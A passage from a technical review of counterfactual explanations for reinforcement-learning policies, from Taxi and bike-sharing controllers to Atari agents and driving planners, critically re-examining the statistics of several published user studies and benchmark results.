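The region contains three of the four possible destinations. If red is missing, the policy picks up the passenger for every real ride, but the search lists (0,0,0,0) as another minimal counterfactual, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the destination affected the pickup. If green or blue is missing, the policy fails to pick up a passenger with a real destination, and the region includes red, for which the ride is already over. Red is more likely to be the missing destination, because the policy is close to optimal.

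Either way, the search finds seven minimal counterfactuals, all at distance 1, and at least one of them is a state that could never occur. The main explanation still holds, because it relies on two states that can occur in play. Moving the taxi down one row makes the policy drive north, back towards the passenger, and moving the passenger to green makes it drive south, around a wall.

Deleting the impossible states before the search would stop it from visiting states in order of distance. For example, a passenger at red going to yellow and a passenger at yellow going to red differ in two factors, so the distance between these states is 2. Both states halfway between them are impossible because the passenger is already at her destination. With those deleted, the shortest chain has three steps. A better method would pass through impossible states, whatever the policy outputs there, and leave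 them out of the results.

The same caution applies to MiniGrid. In the version that Elashkin and Grumberg used, the goal is always in the same corner, yet their factors include its position. A state with the goal one square from that corner is coherent, but the agent never saw one in training. If the agent acts differently there, the reason may be that the input is unfamiliar, rather than that its decision about where to go is brittle.

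### A comparison on a bike-sharing system

A practical controller may have dozens of state factors, compared with Taxi's four. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared four methods on CitiBikes, a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. Self-adaptive systems change their own behaviour as conditions change. In CitiBikes, the controller moves bikes between five stations to prevent shortages. Its state has 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. If each feature had only ten values, there would be $10^{38}$ states.

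The tests covered GANterfactual-RL, the original RACCER, and two newer versions of RACCER that replace the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects sequences of actions. RACCER-Advance searches for future actions that would lead to a different decision. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and searches for different past actions that would have led to one. The tests used 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a great deal, and each method found a counterfactual for 99% of them.

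| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed | States that obey the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 0.0007 seconds | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL also needs about 14 hours of training before it can produce explanations. Including training, it takes less total time than RACCER-Advance only after about 1,400 explanations, though someone who needs immediate answers once training is done may prefer it anyway.

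The rules in the last column are simple, such as that a station cannot hold more bikes than its capacity. The RACCER methods satisfy them automatically because they take their states from the simulator. The generator broke at least one rule in 18% of cases, and it may also have violated relationships that nobody checked, such as those between the weather and demand.

Even the sparsest method changed about 12 of the 38 features, so these counterfactuals do little to identify which feature the decision depended on. Gajcin and colleagues conclude that the RACCER methods stay closer to the original state. The sparsity figures support this, but the proximity scores do not. All four proximity scores lie between 0.557 and 0.567 on a scale where higher is closer, and the original RACCER, which the paper describes as slightly the best, has the lowest score. The three researchers, two of whom also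 developed RACCER, did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

The success rate is high partly because Gajcin and colleagues accepted any change of action. The controller picks a source station, a destination and up to ten bikes, which gives 250 possible actions. Even a state in which it moves seven bikes instead of six counts as a counterfactual, although few people would call that a different decision.

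### Continuous actions

When a policy outputs a steering angle or a braking force, almost any edit to its input changes the output slightly, so almost every edit is valid and there is no smallest one. The engineer has to specify how large a change counts as a different decision. Suppose a car brakes at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian at the kerb, and the braking falls by 1 m/s² for every metre he moves back. The smallest edit that reduces braking to at most 2 m/s² moves him back one metre, and the smallest that reduces it to at most 1 m/s² moves him back two. The engineer would learn more by plotting braking against the pedestrian's position than from either edit alone.

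Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, ask a different question. They keep the starting state and look for a sequence of actions close to the original that would have earned more reward. Their main example is insulin dosing, where the distance adds up the relative change in each dose:

$$D=\sum_{i}\frac{|a_i-a'_i|}{|a_i|+\delta}$$

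The distance measures relative change, so doubling a small dose counts about as much as doubling a large one. The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. In one simulated hour, the method raised the reward from 12.8 to 13.7 at a distance of 1.13, an average change of roughly 6% in each of the 20 doses.

They find such sequences by training a new policy that earns the usual reward minus a penalty for distance. They also tested this approach on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The new policy found a better sequence for 81% of the test flights, but simply rerunning the original policy did so for 61%, so a higher reward is weak evidence that the new actions caused the improvement. Like the work of Tsirtsis and colleagues on treatments, this approach can show how a patient might have fared with other doses, but not which features of the patient's state led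 the policy to choose its doses.

Single decisions may also be the wrong thing to explain. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music recommender that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. Each time, the song may be a reasonable choice, and only the pattern needs explaining. They define a behaviour measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy, with a higher number meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. All their practical examples average some function $g$ of the policy's output over a fixed set $\mathcal{D}$ of observations:

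$$m(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[g(\pi(o))\big]$$

For a continuous policy, $g$ can use the average action, such as how hard a car brakes near cyclists. Rachum and colleagues define what to explain and leave the method of explanation to others. An engineer could compute their measure on a set of recorded scenes, move every cyclist a metre further from the car, and compute it again. The difference would show how much the hard braking depends on the cyclists' distance. The engineer would not have to decide how large a change in braking counts as a different decision in each scene.

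## Experiments with game-playing agents that see images

The states in Taxi and CitiBikes are lists of factors, so someone can edit one factor without changing the others. An agent that plays an Atari game from the screen receives only pixels, typically four greyscale frames of about 80 by 80, or more than 25,000 numbers. An unrestricted search over these numbers would probably return adversarial noise, so some researchers train a generative network to draw the edited screen. Few have tried this. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* covers 54 works that explain agents' actions, and only five of them use counterfactual states.

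### Drawing the edited screen

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) start with a trained agent. Most of its network, $A$, turns the last four frames into a vector $z$ of 256 numbers, and the final layer, $\pi$, turns $z$ into a probability for each action. They aim to redraw the current frame $s$ as it might look if the agent preferred another action $a'$.

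An encoder $E$ compresses the frame $s$ into 16 numbers, $E(s)$, and a generator $G$ redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. If training rewarded only accurate redrawing, $G$ would not use the probabilities, because $E(s)$ can describe the frame without them. The researchers therefore add a discriminator, a network trained to predict the action probabilities from $E(s)$ alone, and train the encoder to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. The encoder then has to leave out information that predicts the action probabilities, so $G$ must use the probabilities to restore it.

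Suppose an agent usually moves right when its ship is near the left edge. The ship's position would help the discriminator, so the encoder tends to drop it. If $G$ receives probabilities that favour moving right, it draws the ship near the left edge, because the ship was there in most training frames with such probabilities.

To change the picture, $G$ needs new probabilities. Simply setting $a'$ to 100% can produce unrealistic frames, since the agent may never output such probabilities in play. The method instead searches for an internal state of the agent that would lead to $a'$. It compresses $z$ with a Wasserstein autoencoder, a type whose training leaves fewer gaps where a code decodes to nonsense, and solves

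$$z_w^*=\arg\min_{z_w}\ \lVert z_w-E_w(A(s))\rVert_2^2+\log\big(1-\pi(D_w(z_w),a')\big)\qquad\qquad s'=G\big(E(s),\,\pi(D_w(z_w^*))\big)$$

Here $E_w$ and $D_w$ are the encoder and decoder of the Wasserstein autoencoder. The first term keeps the new code close to the original, and the second rewards a high probability of $a'$.

This objective does not necessarily select the smallest change. The encoder scales every code to length 1, so the squared distance between two codes is at most 4. Raising the probability of $a'$ from 50% to 99% lowers the second term by 3.9, so the search can lower the objective by going far past the point where the decision changes. The objective also measures distance between codes, not images, and a small change in the code may alter much of the image.

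A more serious problem is that the procedure checks the decision only on the code and never runs the agent on the finished picture $s'$, so a picture captioned "move right" may not make the agent move right. Olson and colleagues argue that the probability of $a'$ is a misleading measure of quality, because it can be high for adversarial examples and for pictures that clearly don't come from the game. Validity therefore shouldn't be the only measure, but it should still be reported.

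Some of the edited frames contain obvious errors. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, one edited frame contains two submarines, although no training frame did. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reproduces an edited frame of Ms Pac-Man in which the player's character is missing.

### Finding the agent that cannot see its ship

Two studies with people used Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at approaching aliens from behind three barriers. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) first reported the study on realism, in which 30 people who were not experts in machine learning rated 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97 and generated frames 4.00. Frames from a reduced version of the method, which kept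 the generator but dropped the encoder, discriminator and Wasserstein autoencoder, averaged 1.93.

The researchers found no significant difference between the generated and real frames ($p=0.458$) and concluded that the generated ones were close to realistic. That $p$-value is surprising, because a gap of almost a point among 30 people would normally be significant. Even if it is right, failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the frames were equally realistic. The same 30 people also rated their understanding of the agent before and after seeing edited frames. Their ratings rose for 15, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7, which was not a significant change either.

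The 2021 study set a more objective task. The researchers trained a second agent with the part of the screen containing its ship masked out. This agent scored about as well as the normal one, and people could not reliably tell the two apart by watching them play. Each of 60 participants watched a video of both agents, said which one had a faulty sensor, and guessed whether that agent could not see the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then saw ten explanations for each agent and answered again.

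Half of the participants saw generated frames. The other half saw real frames from a pool of 25 million. Each was the frame closest to the original, in the agent's internal representation, among those where the agent had taken a different action. Both groups also saw a third picture that highlighted the differences from the original frame.

| Explanation | Right agent before | Right agent after | Named the ship after |
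|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Nearest real frames | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

Nobody in either group had identified the ship beforehand. A person who guessed both answers would be right 12.5% of the time, so the 17% with real frames is little better than guessing.

The paper gives conflicting $p$-values for these results. For the rise from 57% to 90%, it reports 0.0011 in one place and $10^{-9}$ in another. For the real frames, it first claims a significant improvement ($p=0.0009$) but later reports the fall from 63% to 47% with $p=0.1432$. The values 0.0011 and 0.0009 appear to come from a chi-square test that treats each group's first answers as the expected counts for its second ones. Because that test ignores the direction of change, the low $p$-value for the real frames mostly reflects a rise in "can't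 tell" answers from two to seven rather than an improvement.

The same people answered twice, so the proper test compares how many changed from wrong to right with how many changed from right to wrong. The paper doesn't give those numbers, but its totals limit what they could be. For the generated frames, an exact test gives a $p$-value between about 0.002 and 0.02. For the real frames, it is at least 0.06. The improvement with generated frames is well supported, although a $p$-value of $10^{-9}$ is impossible on this test. The fall with real frames could be chance. The difference between the groups afterwards, 27 correct answers against 14, is also very unlikely to be chance ($p\approx0.0003$).

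The weight $\lambda$ on hiding action information from the encoder controls how much the generated frames change. The researchers used 50 for most agents but 100 for the faulty one, to make its changes easier to see. Some of the contrast between the two agents' frames may therefore come from this difference in settings, which may have made the task easier with generated frames.

### Treating each action as a kind of image

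*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler approach based on image-translation networks, which can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the field behind it unchanged. The researchers sort game frames by the action the agent chose, so that all the "left" frames form one category and all the "right" frames another. They then train StarGAN, an existing network that can handle several categories, to translate frames from one category to another.

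Three terms guide the training:

- The adversarial loss rewards the generator for frames that a discriminator can't tell from real ones.
- The classification loss teaches the discriminator to predict the agent's action from a real frame, then rewards the generator when the discriminator predicts the requested action for an edited one.
- The reconstruction loss translates the edited frame back to its original category and penalises any difference from the original frame.

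Training uses the discriminator's prediction in place of the agent's actual decision, so the generator can create an image that produces the desired prediction without changing what the agent does. The reconstruction loss also doesn't measure the size of the edit. It requires only that the original frame be recoverable, which is possible even after a large change.

Huber and colleagues fed the edited frames back to the agents and counted how often they chose the requested action. They used the two Space Invaders agents from the 2021 study and three new agents for Ms Pac-Man. In Ms Pac-Man, eating a power pill briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them for many points. One agent trained on the normal score, another earned rewards only for eating power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived.

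| Agent | Validity, 2021 method | Validity, GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Pac-Man, blue ghosts | 28% | 59% |
| Ms Pac-Man, power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Ms Pac-Man, survival | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, ship masked | 17% | 53% |

The new method also changed fewer pixels in every case. For the blue-ghost agent, it left 73% of pixel values unchanged, compared with 33% for the earlier method. Part of its success came from data preparation. For the Ms Pac-Man agents, the researchers removed duplicate frames, discarded random moves and balanced the number of frames per action. When they skipped these steps for the blue-ghost agent, validity fell from 59% to 45%.

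### Telling three Ms Pac-Man agents apart

People can find a masked object just by noticing which object stays the same. Huber and colleagues tested whether edited frames could also show what an agent is trying to do. They recruited 90 people online and divided them into three groups. Everyone saw five important moments from each Ms Pac-Man agent's play, with the action it chose. One group saw only these moments, another also saw edited frames from the 2021 method, and the third also saw edited frames from the new method.

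Participants chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and scored a point if they named the right one and no wrong one. Naming Ms Pac-Man did not affect the score. The average score out of 3 was 0.80 without edited frames, 1.18 with the earlier method and 1.65 with the new one. Choosing one or two objects at random would score about 0.3.

The new method's group did significantly better than both the group without edited frames ($p=0.001$) and the earlier method's group ($p=0.038$). Huber and colleagues had expected the earlier method to mislead people, so they tested only whether its group did worse than the group without edits. The $p$-value of 0.953 means that its group did better. A test for improvement would have given about 0.05, which is weak evidence for a benefit they had not predicted.

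The researchers excluded people who never looked at the edited frames, wrote nonsense or answered far too quickly. This removed seven of the 30 people in the new method's group, two in the earlier method's group and none in the group without edits. Excluding the least careful people can raise a group's average. But even if all seven had scored zero, the new method's average would have been about 1.27, still well above 0.80. It is less certain that the new method outperformed the earlier one.

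Better understanding did not help people choose an agent. Participants compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them, once to score points and once to survive. The groups did not differ significantly. Huber and colleagues plausibly suggest that this task also requires knowledge of the game. The survival agent lasted about nine times as long as the others but scored less than half as many points as the blue-ghost agent, so someone who correctly saw that it avoided ghosts could still wrongly expect it to score best.

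People didn't like the edited frames either. On a five-point scale, those who saw the earlier method's frames were significantly less satisfied than those who saw none (3.20 against 3.77 in the first task). Huber and colleagues report that the new method did not increase satisfaction, but their figures suggest that it reduced it. Their test for higher satisfaction than in the group without edits gave $p=0.996$ for the first task, so the difference pointed strongly towards lower satisfaction. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the frames.

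### How invalid edits exposed a real flaw

In the later measurement, only 17% or 18% of the earlier method's Space Invaders frames led the agents to choose the action in the caption. The agents choose among six actions, so this is close to the rate expected by chance. Yet the frames helped 27 of 30 people find the faulty agent.

The frames in the 2021 study may have been better than the ones Huber and colleagues measured. Huber and colleagues used the published code and the same agents, but they had to retrain the generator, and their data sets for these agents held about 380,000 frames each. Olson and colleagues typically trained on 25 million frames and found that 2.5 million were enough for useful pictures. Still, this difference seems unlikely to turn a rate near chance into a high one.

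A better explanation is that participants didn't need valid edits to identify the flaw. The ship never moved in the faulty agent's pictures, but it sometimes did in the normal agent's. Someone who looked through ten pictures and noticed that everything except the ship kept changing could name the flaw without knowing whether any single caption was true. When asked what they had relied on, participants most often answered "mostly highlights" (34% of responses), which fits this explanation because the highlights mark only what changed.

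The faulty agent's actions could not depend directly on the ship, so the ship's position was of little use to the discriminator. The encoder could therefore keep that position, and the ship stayed still because the generator copied it into the new frame. Huber and colleagues give a similar reason, and their method also left the ship unchanged for this agent.

The real frames had the opposite strengths. They were realistic, and apart from random moves, the agent had taken the other action in them. But they often differed from the original in many ways, including the ship's position, which was unrelated to the agent's change of action. These confounded edits hid the one clue that participants needed. For this task, keeping irrelevant objects the same mattered more than making a valid edit.

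The generated frames were therefore useful, but they are weak causal evidence. They reflect which objects varied with the agent's actions in the recorded play, and an object can vary with an action without influencing it. Suppose an agent shoots more when few aliens are left, and a mask hides the score from it. The score is high at those moments, so the encoder would tend to drop it and the generator would redraw it along with the aliens. A participant would wrongly conclude that the agent used the score. Conversely, if an object never moves during play, the generator would leave it in place even if moving it would change the agent's action.

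An engineer who can set the game's state can test the ship's effect directly by moving only the ship and comparing the action probabilities. For the faulty agent, they would be identical at every position, because the mask removes the ship from its input. For the normal agent, any difference would be an effect of the ship's position. The pictures still help the engineer decide which object to test, particularly when nobody suspects the ship, as nobody in the study did at first.

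GANterfactual-RL generates a frame in about a hundredth of a second, so anyone who wants to use the pictures themselves as evidence can have a program run the agent on each frame and discard it if the agent doesn't choose the requested action. Every remaining caption would then be true for the input tested, but some requests would go unanswered.

### Four copies of one frame

The agents receive four consecutive frames, but GANterfactual-RL generates only one. To measure validity, Huber and colleagues gave the agent four copies of the edited frame. This input shows no motion, unlike normal play, in which ghosts and bullets move constantly.

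The dinosaur game in *Look Back* (2026) shows how much motion between frames can matter. The player has to avoid obstacles, and the time before a collision is the distance to the nearest obstacle divided by the game's speed, which ranges from 20 to 43 pixels per frame. An obstacle 240 pixels away arrives in 12 frames at the lowest speed and in fewer than 6 at the highest. If an agent receives four copies of one frame, the obstacle appears stationary in its input.

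Copying frames also causes a problem in training. Huber and colleagues label each frame with the action the agent chose after receiving four frames. Two frames can look the same but have different labels because a ghost was approaching in one case and retreating in the other. A generator that receives only the latest frame cannot learn that difference.

The experiment lacks a control in which the agent sees four copies of the unedited frame. If copying alone changes the agent's action, comparing the result for the edited frame with the original action would wrongly attribute the change to the edit. Comparing the copied edited frame with the copied original avoids this error. Huber and colleagues describe the copying only for their own method, but the 2021 generator also draws only the current frame, so its frames probably needed copying too. If so, copying is unlikely to explain the gap between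 the two methods. However, a validity of 70% measures how the agent responds to frozen scenes, which may differ from how it responds during play.

### Attempts to improve on these methods

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, criticise the copied frames and instead generate all four frames. Their generator receives the original frames, the requested action and a saliency map. It learns from the agent's output on the edited frames instead of a discriminator's prediction, which addresses the main cause of invalid edits in the earlier work. A further penalty discourages changes to pixels that the map does not mark.

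They compared the three methods on newly trained agents, three per game. The table gives the range of validity across agents for the Atari games.

| Game | Olson and colleagues | Huber and colleagues | Samadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 71–96% | 66–85% | 94–100% |
| Space Invaders | 71–100% | 30–35% | 46–57% |
| Ms Pac-Man | 76–100% | 25–41% | 39–43% |

SAFE-RL beats GANterfactual-RL in all three games, but fewer than 60% of its edits work outside Pong. The 2021 method has the highest validity in two games, although it hardly ever worked in the 2023 comparison. Samadi and colleagues attribute its high validity to overfitting, since its generator kept repeating scenes. A generator can achieve perfect validity by learning one picture that makes the agent go left and showing it whenever the target action is "left", but that picture would reveal almost nothing about the original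 frame. In Ms Pac-Man, the 2021 method changed at least 90% of the pixels, compared with 56% to 57% for SAFE-RL.

The validity of a method therefore depends heavily on the agents and on how well the generator is trained. GANterfactual-RL's validity in Space Invaders fell from between 53% and 70% to between 30% and 35% when a competing team trained it. Results on realism were also mixed. SAFE-RL scored best for two of the three Space Invaders agents and worst for the third on a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones.

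The saliency map has a drawback that validity scores do not measure. The Breakout tests showed that such maps can be a poor guide to what an agent has learned. If the map fails to mark an object, the penalty makes the generator less likely to change it, whether or not the agent responds to it. An unchanged ship would then be weaker evidence that the ship was masked, because the map could also explain why it did not change. Samadi and colleagues did not test their frames on people. They argue that sparser edits should be easier to understand and cite the two earlier user studies, but neither tested their method.

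*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) edits frames by removing objects. In one Seaquest frame, removing a shark changes the agent's action from moving down and firing to moving down and to the right. In another, removing a diver stops the submarine from moving up, and in a third, removing half of the oxygen bar makes the submarine stay at the surface. Each edit is easy to interpret because a reader can see which object the action depended on. But removal can't show how the action depends on an object's position, and it would miss cases where either of two sharks is enough to make the agent fire.

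Later work has not settled how to make valid, realistic edits to a moving scene. Gajcin and colleagues adapted GANterfactual-RL to a bike-sharing task described by lists of numbers, and even there its edits sometimes broke simple rules. The network in *Look Back* does produce motion, generating each new frame from the previous eight and an action, and can continue for 20 of the agent's decisions. But it is meant to train agents by showing what would follow a different action, so it changes the action rather than the scene.

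When the game's program is available, an engineer can use it to render the altered frames, as Atrey and colleagues did with ToyBox. She can set the ship's position, run the game for four frames, and give those frames to the agent, but she must make sure the aliens and bullets end up where they were in the original frames.

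## Experiments with driving policies

Many driving policies learn by imitation. A network is trained on recordings of human driving to predict the driver's action from what the driver saw. It can come to rely on anything that accompanies the action, including the action's own effects.

### Braking because the brake light is on

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two networks trained on the same recorded drives. Network A receives images of the road and the dashboard, while network B receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. A driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next, so the light predicts the driver's action very well, and network A learns to brake only when the light is on. It makes few errors on the recordings but drives badly, because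 the light is still off when a pedestrian steps out. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a common cause of the braking and the light.

To check whether a driving policy relies on the brake indicator light, an engineer can take a frame in which the driver is braking for a pedestrian, switch off only the light in the image, and rerun the policy. If the policy no longer brakes, its decision depended on the light. The edited frame is realistic because, in every such stop, the pedestrian is in view before the driver brakes.

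Recorded driving alone may not reveal the fault. In recordings that the engineer kept out of training, the light still accompanies the braking, so network A passes the test. She could also check statistically whether the light helps predict the driver's action once she knows the previous state and action. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simple game in which a car must climb out of a valley. The state contained two numbers that the expert player used and a third, a copy of its last action, that it did not use. On their own, the three numbers carried 0.38, 0.71 and 0.65 bits of information about the next action. Given the previous state and action, each carried less than 0.03 bits, and the irrelevant one carried the most. The test finds no causes because the game computes each state from the previous state and action by a fixed rule.

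The dashboard example is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in games by including the policy's last action in its input. In Pong, this policy predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but earned less reward when it played. They also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in a realistic video game. A policy given the car's recent positions predicted recorded driving better than one without them, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). This result is consistent with causal confusion, although results varied widely between runs and poor driving alone doesn't show which input was responsible.

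### When the decision is a planned path

Changing a whole street scene is harder than repainting a dashboard light. STEEX (2022), by Jacob and others, uses a generative model to change how a scene looks while keeping its layout, so it cannot move a pedestrian. OCTET (2023), by Zemni and others, can also move objects. According to a later revision of the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the typical question for such methods is how a scene would have to change for the car to drive on instead of stopping.

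Many newer policies output a trajectory, a list of positions that the car should pass through over the next few seconds, rather than a choice between stopping and driving on. As with a steering angle, researchers have to decide how large a change counts as a different decision. They usually set a threshold on the average distance between the trajectories for the original and altered inputs, the measure that Lusvarghi and colleagues used with Autoware.

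A threshold of half a metre over 2.5 seconds is quite sensitive, since braking at about 0.5 m/s² is enough to reach it. But the measure doesn't include the direction of the change, so speeding up towards a pedestrian can count as much as slowing down for one.

### Removing one object at a time

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) introduce Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis, which removes single objects from camera images. They started with nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, and chose the front-camera frame with the most detected objects in each scene. A program outlined every object, and Google's Gemini image editor replaced one object at a time with plausible background. The resulting data set, Counter-nuScenes, has 3,062 pairs of original and edited images from 210 scenes.

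The experiments used one model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model that takes in camera images, writes about the scene and outputs a trajectory. For each image, the researchers averaged several sampled trajectories and measured how far the average moved when an object was removed from the image.

| Object removed | Number | Average movement of the plan (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 |
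| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 |

As one would hope, a traffic light affects the plan more than the average car, even though it covers few pixels. Among the 119 lights whose colour a program could identify, removing a red one moved the plan by 0.76 m on average and removing a green one by 0.23 m. But fire hydrants rank second in influence, ahead of people, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket.

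Concluding that the model relies on hydrants requires knowing how much of the movement is noise. Panda and colleagues ran everything three times with different random seeds. An object's highest and lowest ranks within its scene differed by 4.7 places on average. Scenes have about 15 objects, so purely random rankings would differ by about 7. The ranks therefore carry some information, but an odd object will sometimes rank first by chance. Panda and colleagues take the instability as a sign that the model rarely relies on a single object. Sampling noise would also produce it, and the published tables do not show how far the plan moves between seeds on unedited images.

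Object size is another problem. The most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for the second most influential. A bigger object may matter more to the model, but removing it also leaves a bigger area of invented background. Removing patches of empty road of the same size would help to separate the two effects.

Removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases. Panda and colleagues see this as evidence that the model does not simply track the most safety-critical object. But about half of the trajectories would move closer if the edits shifted them at random, so the figure is very weak evidence.

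The test conditions were also unusual for the model, which received a single still image with the other cameras blanked out. Panda and colleagues recognise that removing one object at a time misses overdetermined decisions, such as stopping for both a person on the crossing and two red lights.

### Six policies and a pedestrian

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a narrower question and use more controls. They took 246 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, all recorded in Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. They tested three planners that do not use language (LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2) and three vision-language-action models (SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5).

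Each policy planned a trajectory for the original image, for one without the pedestrian and for one that a formula had darkened and tinted blue to resemble night. If $X^O$, $X^R$ and $X^N$ are these three plans and $\bar D$ is the average distance between two plans over 2.5 seconds, the two quantities to compare are

$$F=\bar D(X^O,X^R)\qquad\qquad I=\bar D(X^O,X^N)$$

$F$ measures how far the plan moves because of the pedestrian, and $I$ measures how far it moves because of a change that should not matter. A separate detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images, 8.5% of the images from which the program had removed her, and 89.9% of the darkened images. The removals therefore mostly worked, and the darkening usually left her visible.

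Removing the pedestrian changed the plan more than darkening the image did in only 4% to 23% of scenes, depending on the policy. Darkening is not a well-matched control, because it changes the whole image while removing the pedestrian changes a small part. On a second set of images, from nuScenes, three of the six policies planned to drive faster in the dark, DiffusionDrive by 37%, although a careful driver should arguably slow down.

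Yang and colleagues controlled better for the removal itself by pasting patches of invented background onto empty road. These patches moved the plans only 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did, so most of $F$, though small, is a response to the pedestrian.

### What the 787 cases are

The human driver's car was stationary in most of the 246 scenes, and a stationary car does not need to avoid anyone. Yang and colleagues therefore ran each scene at three speeds: the recorded one, 4 m/s and 8 m/s. They changed only the policy's speed input. With six policies, this gives $246\times6\times3=4{,}428$ combinations of scene, policy and speed, which they call cells.

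In 787 of these cells, the policy's plan made without seeing the pedestrian comes within 1 m of where she walked, after allowing for half the car's width and the size of her body. These are the cells in which she gives the policy a reason to change its plan. This selection also avoids one form of overdetermination. If a red light would have held the car back anyway, the plan made without the pedestrian would usually not reach her, so the cell would not count.

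A cell counts as avoidance if seeing the pedestrian moves the plan by at least 0.5 m on average and increases the average clearance to her by at least 0.5 m. Only 15 of the 787 cells, or 1.9%, meet both conditions. At the recorded speed, the pedestrian must also move the plan further than the darkening does. Yang and colleagues could not apply this third condition at 4 and 8 m/s because they made no dark versions of those plans.

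Most cells fail because the plan barely changes. For each policy, the median change in clearance over its share of the 787 cells is between 0 and 0.03 m, and the median change in planned distance is at most 0.08 m.

Some cells may fail for a worse reason, because average clearance is a poor measure of whether a car stops in time. Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 m ahead of a car moving at 8 m/s. A plan that drives through her ends 10 m beyond her, and its average distance from her over 2.5 seconds is 5.0 m. A plan that brakes hard and stops 4 m short avoids hitting her but stays close to her, so its average distance is 5.2 m. The gain of 0.2 m is too small to count as avoidance.

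The count of 15 may therefore leave out some proper stops. Proper stops can't be the usual response, though, because such a stop would shorten the planned distance by 14 m, and the median distance hardly changed. The finding that these policies seldom plan around the pedestrian is well supported, but the exact figure of 1.9% is less so.

The artificial speeds are another weakness. Only 53 of the 787 cells use the recorded speed, and one of those counts as avoidance. The rate is the same in the other cells, but one case in 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. In the other 734 cells, the speed often contradicts the images. AutoVLA receives four frames from each camera, and if the car wasn't moving, those frames show a stationary view while the input gives a speed of 8 m/s.

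### Sensitivity and correct response

At the recorded speed, 35 of the 1,476 cells met all three conditions for avoidance. At most one of those 35 was among the 53 cells in which the plan would otherwise have come within a metre of the pedestrian.

The plans that moved did not consistently move away from the pedestrian either. In the 121 cells where Yang and colleagues count the plan as having moved, clearance increased in 43 and decreased in 42. DiffusionDrive's plan seldom moved, but when it did, the median gain in clearance was 2.16 m. SimLingo's plan moved in more scenes than the other five policies' plans combined, towards the pedestrian in 32 and away in 13. Some of those 32 could be stops misclassified by the average clearance, but other results also count against SimLingo. On the nuScenes images, Yang and colleagues set the speed to 8 m/s and counted how often each plan hit the pedestrian,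 with and without her in the image.

| Policy | Planned distance compared with the human driver's | Hits with the pedestrian in the image | Hits with her removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5% | 36.6% |

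A policy that used the image to avoid the pedestrian would hit her less often when she appeared in it. DiffusionDriveV2 shows some sign of this. SimLingo hits her slightly more often when she appears, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance. SimLingo was trained in a simulator, so it may not handle real photographs well.

A test that rewarded policies for responding to the pedestrian would rank SimLingo first. Comparing two plans can show that a policy responds to her, but judging whether it responds correctly also requires knowing where she was going and what a safe plan would have been. Judging policies by collisions alone can also be misleading. DiffusionDrive has few collisions, but it plans to drive only half as far as the human did, so it often avoids the pedestrian by never reaching her. It could collide more often if further training made it drive at a normal pace.

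Yang and colleagues suggest that collisions depend more on planned distance than on perception. This is broadly right, but distance doesn't explain everything. AutoVLA hits the pedestrian almost three times as often as Alpamayo-1.5, even though they plan similar distances.

They also tested whether such results carry over to another place. They settled on seven predictions using 88 images from Boston, then checked them on 148 images from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Four of the seven predictions held. For example, the policies ranked in the same order by planned distance, but many of the exact values differed.

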